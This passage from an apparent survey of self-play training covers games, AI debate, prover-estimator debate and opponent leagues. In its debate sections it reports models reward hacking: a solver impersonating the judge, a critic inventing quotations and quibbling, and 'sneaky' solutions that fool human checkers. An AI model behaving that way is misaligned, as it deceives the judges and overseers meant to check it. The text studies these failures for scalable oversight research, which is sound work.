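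SPIRAL's baseline was essential for training on three games, but it was unreliable on the hundreds of new ones. Runs that used it there usually peaked within 40 steps and then fell well below their starting point, so the 62.7 in the table probably reflects an early peak.

Self-play with CRAB added 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base but only 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B. Transfer failed most clearly on Mistral-Nemo, which started at 43.1 and scored 42.7 after imitation on SPIRAL's games and 42.9 after self-play. The GameSmith games raised its score to 48.8 in all, while imitation on non-game problems raised it to 53.7. The large gains from games were mostly in Qwen models, and Mistral-Nemo's result shows that other models may not get them.

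### How much small games leave to discover

AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that no professional had played. Tic-tac-toe has no new moves to discover, because the best moves are known in every position. Perfect play always ends in a draw, so two copies of a model that played perfectly would earn a reward of 0 in every game and could not improve further.

Bluffing is a strategy in Kuhn poker that the rules don't mention. Suppose the first player bets with every king and a third of all jacks. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, it is a bluff a quarter of the time. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, so the second player does no better by calling than by folding, which also loses 1 chip. A model that learned through self-play to bluff in this proportion would have found a strategy that nobody had specified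 in its training, although Harold Kuhn published the game's equilibria in 1950. SPIRAL's win rates against Gemini don't show how close its model came to those equilibria.

The models learned more than a table of correct moves, since they also won some games in larger versions, where knowing the solution to the small game would not be enough. On a five-by-five tic-tac-toe board, which it had never practised on, SPIRAL's model won 27.3% of its games, compared with 17.8% for the imitation model and 5.5% for the base model. In five-card Kuhn poker it won 50.1%, almost the same share as with three cards, while the imitation model fell from 43.6% to 28.6%.

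SPIRAL also lacks search, which AlphaGo Zero used to find better moves than its network would have chosen. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds search by training a separate program on each game through self-play and then training a language model on that program's choices. Any new strategy would then come from the game program, and the language model would only have to learn it.

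Larger games and open conversation leave more room for original strategies. Some GameSmith variants are far too large to solve by trying every line of play, but Li and colleagues measured win rates and benchmark scores, which would not reveal an original strategy. In Adversarial Taboo, the attacker can say almost anything, so there is no list of best moves to rediscover. Cheng and colleagues warn that the game could teach a model to cheat and bluff, but say they did not study whether it did.

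## Training debaters against each other

Debate is also a game between two opponents, but a judge, rather than fixed rules, decides the winner. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed it as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

Two copies of a model see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and self-play trains the model to win it. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

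The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of this, but can assess each point once a debater raises it. The debaters follow a single line of argument, in which each statement is the best available reply to the last, rather than listing every argument for and against the two places.

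Go shows why a judge might need to see only one line of argument. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score. One game between strong players is evidence about the first move, even though the move's true value depends on every possible continuation. Irving and colleagues therefore view AlphaZero as a debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. Unlike the rules of Go, however, a human judge can be misled into picking the wrong winner.

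### What the complexity argument assumes

The proposal came with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can solve the problems in a class called P. If a model supplies an answer with evidence for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. If an opponent can then reply, Alice can win when

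there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict, where 1 means Alice is right. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

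For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The first count is right but the second should be 10, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks the part with the false count, and after about seven splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and check whether one number is prime. About 1,000 splits would be enough to settle the count of primes with up to 300 digits.

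The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. In the example, Bob has to know the true count in every range. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people and real models.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One debater argued for the right digit, and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. The debaters chose pixels by search instead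 of learning through self-play, and they couldn't lie about a pixel's value.

### Debates about stories the judge can't read

Six years later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) described the first training run that made a judge more accurate. The paper reports that the only earlier attempt, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, found no significant gain.

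The debates used hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, so, unlike in the original proposal, one debater always had to argue for something false. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both.

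The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone persuader 72% of the time, even though lone persuaders defended the correct answer only half the time.

The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn of the side in training, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward r was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it. Training used a loss similar to SPIN's, but with a target for how strongly the model should favour the first speech over the second:

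P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the first speech produces 75% confidence and the second produces 55%, P is 80%. If the figures are 71% and 70%, P is only 52%, so the model learns little from near ties. The researchers trained the model in two rounds, adding 7,512 pairs of speeches in each.

The researchers tested the debaters on 433 other questions. The model trained only by imitation won 31% of its debates against the other saved versions, and the fully trained model won 67%. To measure the effect on the judge, the researchers then had each version debate a copy of itself. The judge chose the correct answer 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained model than with the imitation model, even though the debaters had not been rewarded for making the judge more accurate.

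Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Training the consultant raised the share of cases in which the judge believed it from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which gave the judge more of the story. The consultant quoted 70% less, although that figure varied a lot, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated the first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

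Two further versions of consultancy help to show where debate's advantage comes from.

| Format | What the judge sees | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

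Seven of the nine points of accuracy that debate gains over single consultancy come from the judge hearing both sides and comparing them directly. The other two may come from differences in how the consultants were trained, rather than from the debaters' replies. Verdicts were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and could not reply. The experiment therefore supports having an opponent, but gives little evidence that debate works because one side refutes the other's lies.

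The win rate rose by 36 points and the judge's accuracy by 4. A Go program that wins more against a fair range of opponents has improved by definition, because winning is the goal, but a higher win rate in debate shows only that the judge finds the model more convincing. Self-play can train skilled debaters just as it trains skilled game players, but how much that skill favors true answers depends on the judge.

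### Reinforcement learning with a critic

Arnesen's experiment didn't let the debaters choose their answers, so it couldn't show whether debate makes a model answer better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the solver, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, writes a short reply arguing that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The judge stays fixed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

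The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and reached 74.7% with the critic. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the judge-only solver.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% through training, the solver was impersonating the judge or an opponent in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the impersonation didn't appear.

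Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if its verdicts are all correct and around 0 if they are no better than chance. If the solver is right 75% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 75% but a coefficient of around 0, because its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The coefficient fell steadily when the judge worked alone but stayed stable for much longer when it had the critic.

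Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. The researchers pooled four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and estimated a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak. That estimate is overconfident, as they acknowledge, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

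The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its replies grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting replies to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless the developer restricts them.

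The reward also mattered more than the instructions. In most runs, the critic's prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first, but by late in training it rarely conceded and instead pointed out skipped steps or quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training taught it to ignore that instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level.

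Like Composer's shortcuts, the impersonation, the long replies and the quibbling earned reward in ways that nobody had specified.

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by another team in which a solver became more accurate while a critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen at once because the solver can still learn from a judge that is often wrong, as long as it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge comes to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it misjudges most correct solutions, but they still earn more reward on average, so the solver learns to produce them. However, the other team's model could already solve most of its problems at the start, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning.

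Irving and colleagues had also worried that debaters might cycle through the same strategies without improving. Both might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer met any, and then lose to a copy that started lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for this by having solvers debate critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and neither showed clear cycling. However, the versions compared were only 5% of the run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

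### Whether the critic needs training

Debate would be simpler if a developer could prompt a fixed critic instead of training one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model estimated the chance that each solution was correct. The researchers then chose the best of several samples as a substitute for training.

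Suppose a judge scores one solution 0.9 before critique and 0.3 after its strongest critique, and scores another 0.8 before and 0.6 after. Training a solver against the judge alone would favour the first solution, while adding a strong critic would favour the second.

On programming problems, optimising against the judge alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic countered this, but choosing the strongest critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. On visual puzzles, selection helped even without a critic, raising accuracy by about 20 points. On formal proofs, letting the solver reply to the critic lowered accuracy, and giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate.

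Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic did no better than using the judge alone, and they consider it essential to train both sides. The results may differ because of how strongly each method optimizes the solver's answers. Over a long training run, a solver can learn tricks that work against a fixed critic on every problem, but choosing among 50 samples for one question can't teach it such tricks. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests, and says the benefit of a stronger critic might appear only once the solver starts to exploit an ordinary one.

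### How much depends on the judge

Experiments without training show that the same debates can help one judge and mislead another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, but the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Debate can therefore correct misconceptions, though people still got many of the answers wrong.

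Model judges were less consistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the second change could be due to chance. Combining the weighted votes of several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but using several model judges did not significantly help. When similar model judges discussed a case, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, but the reverse was true with a more diverse panel.

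A judge also has to be able to follow the debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy in code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and restored the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, although its replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

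Prover-verifier games, a related design, train the judge as well. In a 2024 OpenAI paper, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct. A larger model learned to write solutions for it in two roles, helpful and sneaky. The larger model earned reward when the small model accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The small model then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and the small model became harder to fool. People checking under time pressure also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, but the sneaky ones less accurately. The method needs known answers to train the judge, so it can't directly replace debate on questions whose answers nobody knows.

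### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can fail even with a reliable judge if the honest debater can't show where an argument goes wrong. Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it arose in experiments, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob has to guess which, because finding out would require factoring the number, a task so hard that a widely used encryption system depends on it. If Alice splits the range he picks into ten again and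 continues for five levels, he guesses right every time in only about one in 100,000 debates. Alice therefore nearly always wins, even though both debaters know that her argument is wrong.

The theorem about PSPACE avoids the problem only by assuming unlimited computing power. A Bob with that much power would simply factor the number.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong. The debate continues on that claim until a person can check what remains.

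If one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true while saying that they can't all be true. If Alice then picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain from obfuscation is now 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she could tell which claim was false, Bob could use similar abilities to adjust his probabilities.

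Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice's average reward in this way with computing power comparable to hers. The computing power required grows at least eightfold with each extra claim at a step, so an argument can have only a few branches at each step.

Alice can win honestly if she knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the argument that most studies support the drug is stable with ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

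The stability requirement excludes some true arguments, because Bob can defeat a delicate argument by slightly doubting many of its parts. The protocol rejects these arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that has since been corrected.

The guarantee may also be hard to use in training. It is that an honest Alice's average reward will be at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the reward in a single debate can vary by as much as 1 in the last round alone. Detecting such a small average advantage in rewards this noisy could take an enormous number of debates.

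In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used this protocol to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training hardly changed the prover. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not produce behaviour a model can learn. Their results are too weak to establish this, because small models that can't break down a claim sensibly would fail under almost any reward. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

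## Choosing opponents: the latest copy, past copies or a league

The worry that debaters might cycle through the same strategies applies to any training in which a model competes with itself. The easiest opponent to provide is the latest copy, which needs no extra storage and is always about as good as the learner. It has often been enough in games. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) lists the opponents that 11 leading game programs trained against, and five of the programs, including AlphaZero, used only the latest version. AlphaStar's developers, however, built up a league of almost 900 stored players.

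### How a rating can rise in a circle

When training goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, a rating can make this look like steady progress. The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a number. A gap of d points predicts that the higher-rated player will win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player who wins 70% of the time is about 147 Elo points ahead. Suppose each version of a program beats its predecessor 70% of the time, and the developer adds up the gaps. If the fourth version returns to the first version's strategy, its rating will be about 441 points higher than the first's. That gap implies that it would beat the first version 93% of the time, but each would actually win half the games.

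Elo ratings can mislead even when every version has played every other. If version A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all at the same rate, Elo gives all three the same score, as a reward model would.

Li and colleagues found what looks like a cycle in an AlphaZero program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Of three versions from successive stages of self-play, the first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. (Their text names the wrong pair for the 63%, but only this reading gives the cycle they describe.) The 54% is weak evidence that the second version is stronger than the third. Each pair played at least 100 games, and over 100 games a player would do that well against an equal opponent about a quarter of the time.

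The evidence from StarCraft II is stronger. Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a reduced version of AlphaStar's training, with one map and one match-up. The last column gives the learner's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over the run.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
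| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring those that win | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half past versions that win | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the latest copy produced a program rated almost as highly as the best method's, but it typically lost to at least one of its predecessors. Training against only past versions prevented this forgetting but made learning much slower.

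### Remedies from games

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against past versions. Berner and colleagues added the current version to the stored set every ten iterations and gave it a quality score equal to the highest in the set. A stored version's score fell slightly each time OpenAI Five beat it and stayed the same when OpenAI Five lost. Versions with higher scores came up more often, so the ones OpenAI Five beat regularly gradually dropped out of its training.

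In fictitious self-play, an older method, each new version learns the best response to an even mixture of all previous ones. Suppose the first version plays rock and the second plays paper. A program that trains only against the latest version would switch to scissors. But against an even mixture of rock and paper, scissors only breaks even, while paper wins half its games and draws the rest. The third version therefore plays paper again. Scissors becomes the best response only once paper makes up more than two thirds of the mixture. As with regret matching, the mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the latest version may still be easy to beat.

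An even mixture wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats. AlphaStar's version, prioritised fictitious self-play, favours the difficult ones. If the learner beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of

(1 − x)²

and its share of games is its weight divided by the total. If the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07. They therefore get about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games. Without the square, the shares would be 7%, 33% and 60%.

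Training against past versions, however they are weighted, can't expose an agent to a strategy that none of them plays. Vinyals and colleagues therefore added exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents.

| Agents | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one for each race in the game | Current main agents and all past players | To beat everyone |
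| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents only | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | To find weaknesses shared by the whole league |

DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player improve by exposing the player's flaws, rather than by trying to beat every possible opponent. All agents regularly add frozen copies of themselves to the league. When an exploiter does this, the system can reset it to the network that imitated people, so that it looks for new flaws. In the reduced experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. But nine of the twelve agents in the full league existed only to help train the other three, and each of the twelve used 32 specialised chips for all 44 days of the run.

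Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculate which mixture of stored players to train against. The method repeats four steps:

1. Keep a collection of players for each side.
2. Play every pair and record the average results in a table.
3. Calculate the equilibrium of that table, which gives the probability of using each stored player.
4. Train a new player to do as well as possible against this mixture, and add it to the collection.

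In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with rock and add paper. Since paper beats rock, the equilibrium of that table is always to play paper, so the next player added plays scissors. Training against the latest copy would produce the same three versions. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new player can beat that mixture, so PSRO stops, whereas training against the latest copy would return to rock.

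In larger games, training finds only an approximate best response, and the table keeps growing. JiangJun uses PSRO for xiangqi and limits the table's size by dropping the stored player with the lowest equilibrium probability whenever it adds a new one. Li and colleagues trained an opponent to beat JiangJun, and it won 8.4% of its games. An opponent trained the same way against the standard AlphaZero program won 25.5%. JiangJun's training used 90 graphics processors.

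### Where cycles are most common

How many stored opponents a program needs depends on how many strategies at its skill level beat one another in circles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of such strategies at each level. The top is widest in the middle. It narrows towards the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, and towards the upper end because results between very strong players depend less on style.

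"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains very long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Each player can use its early moves on its own half of the board as a code to identify itself, and either player can still win or resign afterwards. One could write a set of strategies that read each other's codes and then win or lose as needed to form a cycle. Half a board has room for a code of about 1,000 binary digits, which allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows a cycle of 47. These strategies lose on purpose, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into such cycles.

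Czarnecki and colleagues measured the shape in nine games. For most of them, they created about 1,000 players by running search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They played every pair against each other and calculated the equilibrium of the results. The players in the equilibrium formed the first group. The researchers then removed that group and repeated the calculation on the remaining players until none were left. A group of one means a single player beats everyone below it, while a large group means many players counter each other. The largest groups were in the middle of the skill range.

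They also simulated training with these players. The population began with the weakest players. At each step, the weakest player that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Populations above a certain size, which differed between games, reached the strongest player in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in an artificial game with no cycles, but no size was enough in one made up entirely of cycles.

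A thousand players are a tiny sample, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies. Search programs of different depths also may not resemble the versions that training produces. Li and colleagues found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, with cycles most common among players who won 40–60% of the time. But the researchers used Elo's prediction wherever no games existed between two skill levels. Elo's predictions can't form cycles among themselves, so if there were few games at the extremes, this could account for some of the narrowing.

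The theory suggests that a program that begins by imitating good players starts above the widest part and needs fewer opponents. This might favour language models, which start from human text. But the study included no language models, and a model that writes well may still be only average at poker or negotiation. Calculating the required number of opponents in advance is also impractical, because it would mean working through the whole game.

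### What language models train against

Most self-play systems for language models use only current copies. In Absolute Zero, Self-play SWE-RL and SPIRAL, one network plays both sides. Kuba and colleagues also used one network, because a separate adversary would need extra memory and adversarial training is unstable. SPIN and R-Zero train against only the most recent version of the opponent, while Nash-MD blends the latest version with the starting model.

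Cycles are a greater danger in text games, debates and contests over a judge's preferences than in systems where a verifier checks the answers. With a verifier, a correct solution is correct whoever set the problem, so solvers can forget skills but can't beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. R-Zero's proposer does return to old types of question, which Li and colleagues call mode cycling in their R-Diverse paper, but this is one player repeating itself rather than a series of versions beating each other in a circle.

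Few studies directly test for cycles between a language model's checkpoints (the versions saved during training). Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling between debaters, but their test could have missed a slow cycle. SPIRAL's model won about half its games against a slightly earlier version, which doesn't rule out a slow cycle either.

The closest thing to a count of cycles comes from programs that a language model wrote. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had GPT-4.1 mini write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the model repeatedly modified programs, looking for one that beat the winners of earlier rounds. When a new program had to face the last ten winners instead of only the last one, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77%.

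Yet the programs also improved against 317 human-written opponents when they faced only the latest winner, so cycles and progress can occur together. In a separate test, programs developed to beat one unchanging human-written program did much worse, beating or tying only 27.9% of the human-written programs on average. These experiments never changed the language model's weights, so they show how stored opponents affect a search for programs, but not how such opponents affect the training of a model.

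In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model and varied the strength of its opponent. Qwen2-7B-Instruct played six games, including Connect Four, Liar's Dice and Nim, against a copy of itself, a player that moved at random, or search programs of six strengths. It won 57% of its games against the random player, 35% against the weakest search program and 5% against the strongest. The researchers estimated each move's value from how often it led to a win, then trained the model to prefer moves with higher estimated values.

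Self-play improved the model's results against four test opponents more than any other choice of training opponent did. It also produced the most moves to learn from and the most even balance of good and bad ones. To test whether the amount of data explained the advantage, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the data from games against the weakest search program to match the self-play data, and the results got worse. Also matching the numbers of good and bad moves lowered the win rate by another 3%. But they enlarged the data by resampling moves they had already collected, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from playing more games. None of the training opponents were past copies of the model, so the results support training against an evenly matched opponent but don't show that the latest copy is better than a pool of past copies.

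Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, applied PSRO to code written by GPT-5.2. The model writes programs that solve mazes or drive a simulated car, and it also writes new mazes and traffic conditions designed to defeat the current equilibrium mixture of those programs. The latest program tended to fail in older environments, while the mixture kept its performance. Part of that advantage is expected, because the mixture is calculated to maximize its worst result on those same environments. Environments not used in training are a fairer test. The table gives success rates averaged over two runs.

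| Test | Latest program | All programs equally | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Maze with a locked door | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Maze with a locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Driving in an unfamiliar town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

The equilibrium mixture made no difference in the mazes, which were easier than those in training, and its lead in driving was small and based on only two runs. Choosing equally among all the stored programs was clearly harmful, because many came from early rounds and had never encountered a hard environment. A developer who keeps old versions therefore has to decide carefully how often to use them.

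League-style training of language models is still rare. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, mentions variants in which separate groups of models develop together and evaluate one another. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) describes a pool of eight models that compete on mathematics problems. No model dominated the others, and about 41% of contests were draws, because neither model wins when both answers are correct.

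Every way of picking opponents from this pool beat training a single model, which scored 0.857. Moving gradually towards harder opponents scored 0.878. The default schedule, which moved gradually towards easier ones, scored 0.865, and favouring much stronger opponents scored only 0.861. AlphaStar's rule of concentrating on the opponents that win most may therefore suit language models less well, but the differences are small, and the default ran for eight iterations while the alternatives ran for two.

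### When past copies cost more than they add

Games against old versions use part of the training budget, and on a small budget that loss can outweigh the protection they give. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained small networks for 320,000 games of Big 2, a four-player card game, which took hours on a laptop. The table shows how often the trained player won against three opponents of each kind. A player equal in strength to its opponents would win 25% of the time.

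| Training opponents | Random players | Simple rule | Stronger hand-written strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| The hand-written strategy | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The player trained against current copies of itself did best in every test, even against the hand-written strategy that the third player had trained against. Patwa suggests that old copies mostly expose mistakes the learner has already corrected, and that a longer run might reverse the result. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so a gap of three points could be chance. But training against past copies also gave worse results than training against current ones in all three tests with a second learning method. This agrees with the StarCraft experiment, where training against past versions alone slowed learning and mixing them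 with the latest copy gave the best results.

A pool of past versions did better in a two-player fighting game whose attacks and defences counter each other in a cycle. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) found that a player trained against such a pool, with opponents chosen by AlphaStar's principle, outperformed players from three other methods in direct matches. They then trained a new opponent against each finished player, and the pool-trained player was not significantly harder to beat than players from ordinary self-play. Players from another method beat those from both versions of ordinary self-play in direct matches but lost most often to the specially trained opponents. Neither winning more matches nor training against a pool therefore proves that a strategy is harder to exploit.

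### A round-robin between checkpoints

A developer can check for cycles without further training by saving checkpoints throughout a run and having every pair play each other. Each pair should swap roles between games so that moving first doesn't favour either version, and a draw can count as half a win. In this invented example, each row shows how often that version beats the version in each column.

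| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 30% | 62% | 55% |
| Version 2 | 70% | – | 32% | 42% |
| Version 3 | 38% | 68% | – | 34% |
| Version 4 | 45% | 58% | 66% | – |

Each version beats its predecessor about two thirds of the time, so a developer who compared only consecutive versions would see steady progress. By adding up the Elo gaps, the developer would place version 4 about 390 points above version 1 and expect it to win 91% of their games, but it wins 45%.

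In a run that makes real progress, every figure below the diagonal is above 50%, because newer versions beat all the older ones. Here version 1 beats both version 3 and version 4. To count the three-way cycles among n versions, let w be the number of others that each version beats, and calculate

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all versions

The first term is the number of possible triples. The second is the number of triples in which one version beats both others, which can't be cycles. The four versions beat 2, 1, 1 and 2 others, so the number of cycles is 4 − (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 2. One cycle consists of versions 1, 2 and 3, and the other of versions 1, 2 and 4.

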